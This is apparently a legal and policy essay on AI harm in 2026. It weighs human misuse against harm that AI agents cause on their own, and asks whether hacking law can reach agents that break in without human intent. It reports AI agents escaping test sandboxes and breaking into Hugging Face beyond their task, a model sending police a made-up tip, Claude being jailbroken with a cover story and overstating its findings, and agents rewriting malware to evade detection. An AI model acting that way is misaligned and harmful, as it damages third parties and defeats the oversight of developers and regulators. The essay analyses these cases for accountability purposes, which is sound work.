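This improvement disappears if the five take over the others' work. If each now runs ten times as many agents, and its risk grows in proportion from 2% to 20% a year, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Concentration reduces the danger only if there are fewer agents in total or if the remaining organisations are more careful with them. Chip controls could limit the number of agents in the countries they cover. Vetting could select more careful organisations if developers judged customers on how well they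 supervise their agents as well as on their honesty.

The main incidents of 2026 seem to count against this argument, because they happened at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, which were among the few organisations with access to the most capable models. But these organisations also investigated the incidents and published much of what they found. An obscure company with the same models might not have noticed, or might have kept quiet. Limiting access to a few organisations may therefore make undirected harm easier to find, even if it doesn't make such harm rarer.

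Controls that rely on scarce computing power also become less effective over time. Egan and Heim note that developers keep getting the same results with less computing power, so the government might have to lower its threshold. Each reduction would cover more customers who pose no danger. The controls can still be worthwhile if they give developers a few years to learn to supervise their agents better, but chip licences don't make developers use the time that way.

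Customer records also make it easier to trace an agent after it has caused harm. In the delivery example, the competitor could give its cloud company's logs to investigators, who would find in them the address of a server that the design studio was renting. The studio would be innocent, but the login records for its account would include the address the agent had connected from. If that address belonged to another cloud company, that company's customer records might include the delivery company's name.

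A civil court could then decide whether the delivery company had been careless, even if nobody in this chain meant any harm. The tracing fails if any link is missing, for instance because the agent connected through Tor or the second cloud company had already deleted its records. Many cloud companies keep login records for their own purposes, but the 2024 proposal would require them only for foreign customers, so it would not guarantee such records for the design studio's account.

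## The case that human misuse is still the greater danger

The rules against AI misuse would need little correction if nearly all serious harm still came from people who intended it. Supporters of this view can accept that AI agents broke into outside computers in 2026 without being told to, but argue that such cases are rare compared with ordinary crime and spying, and that AI makes criminals and spies more capable. Customer checks, vetting and prosecution would then target the right people, even if they often fail to stop them.

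### People in charge of a largely automated attack

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirms a handful of break-ins.

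The spies built software that split each attack into small technical tasks and passed them to copies of Claude Code. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, such as mapping networks, writing attack code and sorting stolen data. In one example, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours copying and sorting a database, while a person spent 5 to 20 minutes deciding what to take.

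In those minutes, people chose the targets, approved the move from looking around to breaking in, authorised the use of stolen passwords and made the final decision about which data to steal. In a shorter summary, Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six such decisions per campaign. Chinese state spies are unlikely to appear in an American court, but a prosecutor would have little trouble proving intent.

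Access rules also had a target, and Anthropic banned the accounts as it found them, over about ten days. But the spies had got in by claiming to work for genuine security firms that were testing defences, and Anthropic detected them by their sustained activity rather than the names on the accounts. That kind of detection might have worked just as well with no human behind the attack. Chip controls were irrelevant because the group was using an American company's model over the internet.

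### More attackers, with less skill

The method has since spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, reports its use by every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. People still set the targets and reviewed what the agents stole.

One Russian-speaking operator, whose methods match those of state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. When a security product detected the operator's malware, AI agents rewrote the malware until the product no longer detected it. The operator intervened mainly to adjust the agents' instructions. In a separate break-in, the operator stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

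Anthropic also describes individuals running campaigns that a year earlier would have needed many skilled people. This is probably the strongest argument for concentrating on misuse. Suppose 10,000 people would like to rob companies online but only 100 know how. If AI gives the skill to one in ten of the others, there are 990 new attackers, even though nobody has become more malicious.

Sandra Joyce, who runs Google's threat intelligence group, told a House subcommittee in June that criminals had used an AI model to help find and exploit a zero-day, a software flaw that the maker doesn't yet know about (Joyce, 2026, *Testimony of Sandra Joyce*). They planned to use it against many victims at once. It was the only confirmed case Google had seen, but Joyce expected that other such exploits were already in use. Google had also seen a suspected Chinese group use agents to probe Asian technology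 firms, and a North Korean group send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse ways of attacking software.

Google stopped the criminals' plan by getting the flaw fixed, which would have protected the software's users from any attacker. Joyce also warned that attackers can get good results from less advanced models by building the right software around them. If so, restricting only the most capable models will leave many attackers with what they need.

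Anthropic's experience gives slightly more support to access restrictions. It found no one using its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, for malicious hacking, and it credits the models' safeguards. However, fewer people could use Mythos, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects.

### False fronts and stolen keys

People also directed the influence operations that OpenAI exposed on 8 October 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes one from Russia and one from Iran. The Russian operators ran a sham research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there, and used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that nearly 100 articles appeared under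 their names in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers.

OpenAI gave the Russian operation five out of six on a scale of how far such campaigns reach, the first it had disrupted at that level. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators claimed to have emailed schools in Lima, posing as the local education authority and ordering them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned a controversial nationalist. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press. The operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so OpenAI doesn't take their reports of success at face value.

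People can forge emails without AI, and OpenAI thought both operations closely resembled those from before AI, with some of the work made easier. The two operations are good evidence that people still cause this kind of harm, but weak evidence that AI has made those people much more dangerous.

They also show how easily a determined person can get past an identity rule. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, so the Russian operators used VPNs, which hide where a connection comes from. Their research centre employed local people who apparently had no idea whom they were working for, so any check on those employees would have found honest researchers.

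Thieves can also use an honest customer's identity. Anthropic describes criminals, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters, who stole keys that let a company's software use AI models, then used one of the keys for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. A KYC rule doesn't work if the seller sees somebody else's name, even when a human intends the harm. The imaginary agent that took over a design studio's cloud account would have posed the same problem.

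### Why better alignment could help the wrong people

Progress on misalignment may make misuse worse, at least with the very capable future AI that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person with an elaborate harmful plan needs an AI system that keeps to it.
2. Alignment techniques make systems dependable in this way. Training a model on people's ratings, for example, makes it more helpful and honest, which is as useful to a poisoner as to a chemist.
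3. The techniques can serve almost any goal. A developer can use them to make a model pursue its own ambitions. So can anyone who steals or downloads the model, because a little extra training can undo the safety training it came with.
4. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding ways around the refusals, and there is no compelling reason to expect this to stop.
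5. Some users or developers will want to do serious harm, and better alignment makes it more likely that one of them succeeds.

The espionage campaign fits several of these steps. Claude followed instructions well enough to do most of the work, and a cover story was enough to overcome its training against harmful requests. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, so the spies had to check its results. These faults protected the victims a little, and a more honest model would have been more useful to the spies.

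One objection is that developers could align a system with everybody's interests rather than its user's wishes, so that it would not help one person harm another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that this is possible in principle, but in practice others could retrain the system to serve narrower goals. A very capable agent might also resist misuse on its own if that were one of its goals. But customers want assistants that follow instructions, and many safety researchers want systems that humans can correct and redirect, which could also let people who intend harm redirect them.

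Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the matter "necessarily speculative" and don't rank the two dangers. They give a reason to expect misuse to grow as alignment improves, so their argument supports the claim that misuse is the greater danger only if alignment largely succeeds. The break-ins of 2026 suggest that alignment hasn't largely succeeded yet.

They are more optimistic about governance than about technical fixes, because a rule that reduces one danger rarely increases the other. They list know-your-customer (KYC) rules, clearer liability and outside risk assessments as measures that might reduce both. They don't explain how a customer check would restrain a misaligned system whose customer is honest.

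### Counting directed and undirected harm

Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of AI harm that humans direct. Bengio and colleagues find that scams, blackmail and similar uses of AI-generated content are well documented, but systematic data on how common and severe they are is limited. They discuss malicious use and malfunctions separately and don't say how much harm comes from each.

The largest count of misuse comes from Anthropic, which analysed 832 accounts it banned for breaking its rules on hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of them used AI to make malware or other attack tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). When Anthropic searched for break-ins by its own models during tests, it found four.

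One figure counts banned accounts and the other counts incidents, so their ratio doesn't show that misuse is 200 times as common. Some of the accounts may have been used against dozens of victims and others against none. The figures also cover different periods, and the four break-ins came from Anthropic's tests rather than from its customers' agents.

The way Anthropic found the accounts also made it more likely to find human wrongdoers. Its automated safeguards and investigators were looking for customers who broke the rules. If an honest customer's agent had entered somebody else's server on its own, Anthropic might have missed it or banned the customer as a hacker. A count like this can therefore depend on the assumption it would be used to test, that a human wrongdoer is behind the misuse.

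Public databases have a different bias. The AI Incident Database collects harms and near misses mostly from news reports, which cover a fake video of a politician but may not cover an agent that deletes a small firm's files. The AI risk repository sorts the risks that published documents describe, so it shows what writers worry about rather than what happens.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Of those asked, 73% thought that AI helping dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses deserved substantial or extreme concern, and the same share said this of authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. A catastrophe caused by an AI system with badly set goals was not among the five scenarios that worried them most. But the researchers rated concern rather than likelihood, and they answered long before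 the break-ins of 2026.

| Evidence | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's banned accounts | 832 accounts that broke its rules on hacking | Other companies' models, and probably most accidents |
| OpenAI's influence reports | 30 covert operations exposed in two and a half years | Operations nobody found, and every other kind of harm |
| Lemieux and Abouzeid's sample | 18 incidents from 2026 | Misuse that humans directed, and incidents nobody disclosed |
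| AI Incident Database | Harms and near misses, mostly from the news | Events that reporters never hear about |
| AI risk repository | Risks described in published documents | How often any of them happen |
| Grace and colleagues' survey | Researchers' level of concern | Actual events, and opinion since 2023 |

Undirected harm is probably the more undercounted of the two, because the public learns of it mostly from company disclosures. In October 2026, for example, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide during a test. Bot Mutiny notes that the police complained that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report this. Without the disclosure, anyone reading the tip would probably have blamed a human hoaxer.

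Much misuse goes unrecorded too. Fraud victims often don't report it, and developers can't monitor models that criminals run on their own computers. Still, people who lose money to a scam usually know that someone has wronged them. Police forces and corporate security teams also look for offenders, while few organisations outside the AI developers look for accidents caused by AI agents.

### Rare disasters and more capable systems

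Even a perfect count of past incidents could be a poor guide to future danger. Suppose misuse causes 1,000 incidents a year that cost $1 million each, or $1 billion in total. Suppose also that an undirected disaster costing $3 trillion has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year. The disaster's expected cost is $3 billion a year, three times that of misuse, but ten years of records would have a 99% chance of containing no such disaster.

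People who worry more about misuse can make the same calculation for their own worst cases. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several AI companies added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think a small group in control of sufficiently powerful AI could subjugate everyone else. Rare disasters are therefore a reason to distrust the record, but they don't show which danger is greater.

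Sienicki and Sienicki separate evidence from existing systems from extrapolation to future ones, and they decline to estimate the probability of extinction. They also insist that each step toward a catastrophe needs its own support. By that standard, the theft of 300,000 identity records doesn't show that terrorists will soon have an engineered virus, and the attack on Hugging Face doesn't show that AI systems will seize power.

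More capable systems will probably need fewer human decisions. If the spies of 2025 had chosen only the target, there would still have been someone to identify, refuse or punish. But they would have left more decisions to the agent, including how much damage to do along the way. A spy who wanted only a ministry's files might find that the agent had also shut down a hospital's network. Rules that kept the spy from using the agent would have prevented both harms, so rules against misuse can also prevent some harm that no person directed.

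Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add a reason to work on misuse even if the two dangers are equally large. Misuse depends heavily on things governments can change, such as who has access to powerful AI and who monitors the people using it. Once somebody releases a system that is able to disempower humanity and has that goal, laws and institutions can do little. This applies to a sudden takeover, though, not to a gradual one or to a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. It is also a reason to regulate developers before they release anything.

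Even if misuse is a much greater danger, the existing rules could still leave a serious gap. A small share of undirected attempts can make up much of what gets past the rules, as in the earlier example with invented numbers. A government that already has strong rules against misuse might therefore prevent more harm by adding a safeguard against accidents than by checking customers a second time.

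## Whether criminal law can reach a break-in that no human intended

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face on their own. A person who did the same would almost certainly face charges, but no prosecutor is known to have charged anyone over the AI break-ins of 2026. The main reason is that American hacking law requires proof of intent, and the people involved seem to have intended only a test.

### What the federal hacking law requires

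The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress passed in 1986 to expand a 1984 law, is the main federal law against hacking. It now covers almost any computer connected to the internet. Different parts of one offence can require different states of mind.

| Offence | What the defendant must intend or know | What the defendant need not intend |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information | Intends to access the computer without authorisation | Any damage or profit |
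| Computer fraud | Accesses the computer knowingly and intends to defraud | Any damage |
| Damaging a computer by sending code | Sends the code knowingly and intends the damage | Entering the computer |
| Reckless damage | Intends the unauthorised access and is reckless about the damage | The damage itself |
| Causing damage and loss | Intends the unauthorised access | The damage or the loss |

Reckless damage looks like the most promising offence for prosecutors to charge. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) advises companies that it could apply to a developer that tells a highly capable model to exploit security flaws, deliberately turns off its safeguards and leaves it some route to the internet. A prosecutor could argue that the developer recklessly disregarded a known risk.

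But in this offence, recklessness applies only to the damage. The prosecutor must still prove that somebody intentionally accessed the victim's computer without authorisation, and someone can leave a route open without intending anyone to use it. Damage may also be hard to prove, because the CFAA defines it as harm to the integrity or availability of data or a system. An agent that only reads a private file may not have caused any.

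Justice Department guidance adds to the difficulty. It requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). A contractor who logs in to a client's database, unaware that the client has just cancelled the contract, would lack that knowledge, and so would a developer who thinks its agents are still inside a sealed test.

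### The program that spread too far

People who think the CFAA could cover a runaway AI agent often point to Robert Morris. In November 1988 Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from one computer to another. He wanted to show how weak network security was, and he designed the program to go unnoticed. It was supposed to skip any computer that was already running a copy. Morris worried that administrators would keep the program out by making their computers falsely report a running copy, so he made it copy itself anyway one time in seven.

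He badly underestimated how many copies this would produce. Computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres slowed down or crashed, and dealing with the program cost from $200 to more than $53,000 at each site. Morris and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for stopping it, but the network was so clogged that the instructions arrived too late.

At his trial and on appeal, Morris argued that the government had to prove he intended the damage as well as the access. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeals court held that only the access had to be intentional, and upheld his conviction. He received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

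Morris was guilty of accessing the computers even though he did not choose them one by one and gave the program no further instructions after releasing it. The case therefore supports prosecutors on one point, that a developer can't escape the CFAA merely because its agent worked unsupervised. Cohen and colleagues also cite *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), in which a court allowed a claim over a remote software update that had caused damage nobody intended.

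The comparison fails for the access itself. Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers without permission, and Porsche chose to send its update to its customers' cars. OpenAI's staff chose practice targets that the agents were allowed to attack and tried, though badly, to keep them away from everything else. The Morris court relied on a 1986 Senate report, under which a result is intentional only if it was the person's "conscious objective". Congress had replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" that year partly to protect people who stumble into somebody else's files.

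A closer modern equivalent of Morris would be a student who tells an agent to enter as many hospital networks as possible without disturbing anything, then finds that the agent has deleted patient records. The student would have intended the access but not the damage, and *Morris* would help to convict them.

### An engineer, a manager and a company

Suppose an engineer sets up a hacking test, switches off the model's filters and gives the agents practice targets that belong to the engineer's own company. Overnight the agents escape and break into another firm. The engineer intended some break-ins, but only authorised ones. Federal law punishes someone who wilfully causes another to commit a criminal act, so a thief can't avoid guilt by sending an innocent child to fetch the goods. That rule doesn't help the prosecutor much here, because the engineer wilfully sent the agents only to the practice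 targets.

The engineer would be in a much worse legal position if they had been awake, watched the agents enter the other firm's servers, and let the agents continue out of curiosity. A prosecutor could then argue that the access had become intentional. Published accounts of the Hugging Face break-in don't describe anything like this.

A manager who ignored warnings is probably a better target for prosecutors than the engineer. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in AI governance, told Johnson that only the first company to have such an incident could claim ignorance. He thinks that after the second, third or fourth, another incident is at least "knowing", because companies are aware of what their products can do.

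This argument is stronger for recklessness than for knowledge. Suppose one hacking test in a hundred ends in a break-in at some outside company. A manager who approves one test is aware of a 1% risk, and might be reckless to take it without a good reason. If the manager approves 500 independent tests, the chance of at least one break-in is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%. The manager then knows a break-in is coming, but not which test will cause it or who the victim will be.

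The American law professor Kenneth Simons discusses this problem in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012). A builder who puts up enough skyscrapers can be almost sure that some workers will die, yet the law does not usually treat the builder as having knowingly killed them. The manager of the 500 tests could use the same argument. And most CFAA offences require intentional access, so even proof of knowledge might not be enough.

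Prosecutors might also accuse the manager of wilful blindness, which courts can treat as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court required that a person believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately avoid learning of it. A manager who suspects an attack and tells staff not to check the logs would meet both requirements, but one who misunderstands an alert and lets the test continue would not. By OpenAI's own account, its leaders in early July fit the second description.

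A criminal case against the company usually depends on a case against someone who works there, because American courts normally treat an employee's state of mind as the company's. Since *New York Central v. United States* (1909), a company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits as part of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. If neither the engineer nor the manager had the necessary state of mind, the court may have none to attribute to the company.

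Combining what different employees knew can help a prosecutor a little. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a bank failed to report a customer who withdrew more than $10,000 in cash at a time by using several smaller cheques. The court let the jury treat the bank as knowing everything its employees collectively knew. At OpenAI, one team had seen forbidden internet access in May, and others saw the agents' message board in June. A jury might combine these facts into corporate knowledge that the agents could get out, but they wouldn't establish a plan to enter Hugging Face.

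In large organisations, it may be unclear whose state of mind to examine. In *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, Coco (2026) calls this the "problem of many hands", in which programmers, engineers, managers and users all contribute to what an AI system does, making it hard to identify one person responsible for a crime.

### Replacing the word "agent" with "employee"

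Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, testified about this gap at a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026. He suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in any of the long reports on the OpenAI incident. Johnson quotes him as saying the result would read "like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt".

If OpenAI's agents had been employees who broke its rules while trying to do well on a company task, prosecutors could have argued that OpenAI was guilty too. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a hotel's purchasing agent threatened to stop buying from a supplier that would not pay into a local fund. An appeals court upheld the company's conviction under competition law, even though company policy forbade such threats and the employee's manager had told him not to make them. A company that replaces its staff with AI agents may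 therefore reduce its criminal risk, even if the agents behave just as badly.

Leonard Bailey, who used to lead the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not be looking at a CFAA charge under the current law. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) describes this as the general view, since nobody at the companies decided to break in. It also reports a suggestion that prosecutors might be more interested if the agents had come from a Chinese company or had attacked critical infrastructure, but neither circumstance would show that a human intended the break-in.

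Ohm accepted that criminal law has a role. But Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that he told senators the need to prove intent could limit hacking law, because Congress wrote that standard for human perpetrators. Most of his proposals therefore concern civil law. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* lists two of them: a right under the CFAA to sue developers and deployers when an AI agent carries out a cyberattack, and strict liability for serious injury or death.

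The CFAA already lets victims sue, but only over a violation of one of its criminal offences, so they, like prosecutors, must prove the mental element. The new right to sue in Ohm's amendment would be useful mainly if it removed that requirement.

### Who "accesses" a computer when an agent does the work

The CFAA punishes whoever "accesses" a computer, and that word was central to a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional AI agent, the Assistant, that can shop for a customer. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on what to do next. Amazon told Perplexity to keep its agents out of the Amazon store, then sued in November 2025. In March 2026 a district court issued a preliminary injunction against Perplexity.

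The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned that injunction on 4 August. Judge Milan Smith wrote the opinion, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026). It was the first ruling by a federal appeals court on AI agents and the CFAA, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Smith's reasoning on access went roughly as follows:

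1. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person. The word includes companies but not software.
2. However advanced the Assistant is, it is a tool, so it can't be the one that accesses Amazon's computers.
3. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. Receiving screenshots and sending instructions to the Assistant is not, by itself, entering Amazon's computers.
4. The customer therefore accesses Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

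Smith also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts interpret an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity were breaking the law, its customers might be guilty of helping it, and Smith thought it unlikely that Congress had meant to criminalise shopping with an AI assistant.

The ruling doesn't protect OpenAI on this point. Perplexity could say that its customers were using the tool, but OpenAI was running the agents itself, so if an agent is a tool, OpenAI looks like its user. Smith also left open whether a developer might control an agent closely enough to be the one that enters a computer, and whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, such as for negligence.

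The hard question of intent remains, because Amazon's customers meant the Assistant to visit Amazon. Suppose a customer asks an agent for cheap concert tickets and it breaks into the box office's computers. Under Smith's reasoning, the customer might be the one who accessed them, but not intentionally, and the agent's own plans wouldn't count because a tool is not a person. Just Security describes a similar problem in criminal law more widely. The law has traditionally treated a technology's operator as the responsible party, but agentic AI can act in ways its operator did not plan.

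The rule of lenity makes it less likely that a court will close this gap by itself, because a judge who had to choose between a narrow and a broad meaning of "intentionally accesses" would have a reason to choose the narrow one. The ruling is limited, though, to one product and the evidence early in the case.

### A lawsuit that requires knowledge rather than intent

California's own hacking law, section 502 of the Penal Code, applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone else's computer to be accessed. It differs from the CFAA in two ways that could help a claimant. It requires knowledge, which is easier to prove than intent, and it covers causing access, which a developer might do without entering a computer directly.

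On 29 September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in a state court in San Francisco, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in violated section 502. LASST doesn't own any of the computers involved, so it sued under California's unfair competition law, which lets a claimant rely on a violation of another statute. It must show an injury of its own, and it says its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and others about the break-in, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). California's Supreme Court accepted a similar injury in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023).

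LASST's complaint alleges that the agents knowingly accessed Hugging Face without permission, and that employees or officers caused this "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (reported in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

The evidence about the agents is better, because some of them wrote that the attack was outside their task and unethical. But a court would have to accept that software can know something and that its knowledge belongs to the company. The Ninth Circuit's view of agents as tools counts against this. In the same case, the court held that section 502 focuses on the person who accesses a computer or causes the access. A federal court's reading of state law does not bind California's courts, so LASST may have gained something by suing in one of them.

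Employees can know about a break-in, but the timing is a problem for LASST. The agents were inside Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI says it did not connect them to the break-in until 20 July. Wilful blindness could substitute for knowledge if someone strongly suspected an attack and avoided checking. OpenAI's decision not to run its better monitoring system on these tests might be evidence of this, but people also leave monitors off to save time or because they trust the sandbox. LASST has less to prove than a prosecutor would, because in a civil case it only has to show that its account is more likely true than not.

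LASST also relies on the Californian rule against blaming an AI system's autonomy, but it must still prove that someone acted knowingly.

LASST wants an injunction rather than damages. The order would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing other people's computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents. If "knowingly" refers only to what employees know, OpenAI could have an identical accident without breaking the order. The injunction would prevent much more if the court also counted what the agents knew, or if OpenAI changed its tests for fear of being found wilfully blind.

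OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri called the break-in a serious incident but said the lawsuit was "completely without merit". Hugging Face itself has not sued. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said there were "structural reasons" for that.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Sokhansanj argues that AI agents are testing hacking law's assumption of human intent, and thinks Congress may need to act. Two senators, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Chris Murphy, had already announced a bill on 1 October. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the CFAA to make operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking by their agents. Graham reported that the senators had introduced the bill, but LaCasse said only that they planned to.

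A Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), describes different tests for operators and developers. An operator would be liable if it knew that an agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when it knew, or should have known, that the agent could hack. The Attorney General and state attorneys general could bring cases, and Murphy said that executives might go to prison.

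Roll Call describes the test for operators more loosely, saying that users would be liable for "reckless deployment". This difference could change the outcome of many cases. Suppose a small firm gives an agent its passwords and permission to do whatever it takes to recover a lost file, and the agent breaks into a supplier's server. The firm may have been reckless, but it did not know that the agent would hack anyone.

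The test for developers departs further from existing law. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, so prosecutors would not need to show that anyone at the company was aware of the danger. That difference may hardly matter in practice, because developers routinely evaluate their models' hacking ability and publish the results. Most cases would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable.

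The bill would probably have covered OpenAI in July. The company was measuring how well its models could hack, so it knew they could. Its lawyers would argue that a sandbox was a reasonable safeguard, and prosecutors would reply that the agents had already escaped from it in May. Tests of hacking ability often have to run without the usual filters, so courts would have to judge the sandbox and the monitoring rather than the missing filters, or the law could make useful safety testing a crime.

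Several kinds of undirected harm would remain outside the bill:

- A developer takes every reasonable precaution, but its agent finds a flaw that nobody knew about and breaks into a bank.
- An agent harasses customers or manipulates a share price without hacking anything.
- An operator uses an ordinary office agent and has no reason to expect it to break into a computer.
- Someone downloads an open-weight model, strips out its safeguards and loses control of it. The developer's safeguards may have been reasonable when it released the model, and the developer may be in a country that won't cooperate with American prosecutors.

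An agent with no owner would also have no operator to charge. Prosecutors might still be able to charge its developer if they could identify the model and show that its original safeguards were inadequate. In that respect, the bill depends less on a human wrongdoer than the CFAA does now, but it still requires a company that prosecutors can charge.

*Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Hawley summarized the principle as "if you break it, you pay for it". That describes civil liability well, since its purpose is to make people pay for harm, but it is a weaker argument for sending someone to prison. Bailey also doubts that an amendment would help, because hacking law is supposed to be neutral about technology.

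In early December, House Democrats signalled that they wanted new rules for AI companies, while Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). The Republican complaint may be fair for some laws, but it is less convincing for the CFAA, because stricter enforcement can't help prosecutors prove intent when no human intended the break-in.

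### Recklessness, negligence and liability without fault

Criminal lawyers outside the United States have been working on the same problem, especially for weapons. Coco distinguishes crimes committed *with* AI from crimes committed *by* AI. A person who manipulates an enemy's targeting system so that it strikes hospitals commits a crime with AI, much as they might with a gun. Some scholars use the term "hard AI crime" for harm caused by a system acting unpredictably, when nobody's wrongful act explains it. The Hugging Face break-in may be one, unless a court finds that letting the tests continue was itself a wrongful act.

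Coco considers a general who knows that an autonomous weapon has mistaken civilians for soldiers before. Under pressure to get results, the general uses it in a city anyway, and it destroys a school. The general didn't want this but knowingly took the risk. The International Criminal Court normally requires intent and knowledge, so a charge there might fail. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for the war crime of attacking civilians, and by that standard the general could be guilty.

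Congress could make a similar change by extending the CFAA's recklessness standard to cover the access as well as the damage. A manager who knew that agents had escaped twice, and restarted the test without a proper repair, might then be guilty. But recklessness requires awareness of the risk, so a manager who reads every alert would be easier to convict than one who never looks. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record each decision to weaken a safeguard, including the risk assessment and who approved it, because careful analysis can be a defence. But prosecutors will use the same record if it shows that staff saw the danger and went ahead for a poor reason.

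A negligence standard avoids this problem, since a manager who should have looked is also at fault. Coco notes that international criminal law has deliberately set its threshold higher than negligence, but thinks lowering it could hold careless designers and users to account. The usual objection is that prison is too harsh for someone who only made a mistake. That objection seems weaker when the defendant is a company, which can be fined but not imprisoned. It also seems weaker when the mistake is very serious, so legislators could limit the offence to gross negligence.

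American law already allows conviction without proof of intent or knowledge in some narrow cases. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain, over rats in a food warehouse in Baltimore. Prosecutors did not have to prove that Park knew the food was contaminated, only that he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem and failed to do so. The law allowed him to defend himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent it. He was fined $50 on each of five counts.

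A comparable offence for AI break-ins could apply to an executive whom nobody had warned. Small fines like Park's would hardly worry someone running an AI company, but heavier penalties would be hard to justify without proof of fault. Some scholars suggest strict criminal liability for AI-enabled attacks in war. Coco discusses Christine Carpenter's proposal to apply it to "ultrahazardous" attacks, which carry a large risk that reasonable care can't eliminate. This would be a major departure for international criminal law, and Coco says only that it may be necessary.

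### Punishing the AI system

If no human is guilty, a court could in theory convict the AI system. In *AI Systems Under Criminal Law* (2020), Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor ask whether a system can commit a criminal act and have the corresponding state of mind and the mental capacities needed for responsibility. One of their examples is the Random Darknet Shopper, a program by two Swiss artists that spent $100 in bitcoin each week on random goods from an illegal market. It bought ecstasy tablets, and in 2015 the Swiss police seized the tablets and the computer. They later returned the computer and charged nobody.

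That program chose at random, so it had nothing like intent. OpenAI's agents come closer to Lagioia and Sartor's second requirement, because some of them described the attack as wrong before joining it. It is much more doubtful that they have the capacities needed for responsibility. Coco thinks they don't, at least as people usually understand AI, because they have no awareness, can't feel guilt and can't suffer a penalty. He thinks punishing them would be incoherent as well as impractical.

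In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch argue that criminal law could treat AI systems much as it treats companies, which courts already convict although they have no minds either, without becoming incoherent. They nonetheless prefer smaller changes to the criminal law for humans and wider civil liability. The comparison also has a weakness. A fine takes money from a company's owners, who can then replace its managers, whereas an AI system usually has no money and no comparable owner except the developer, whom a court could punish directly.

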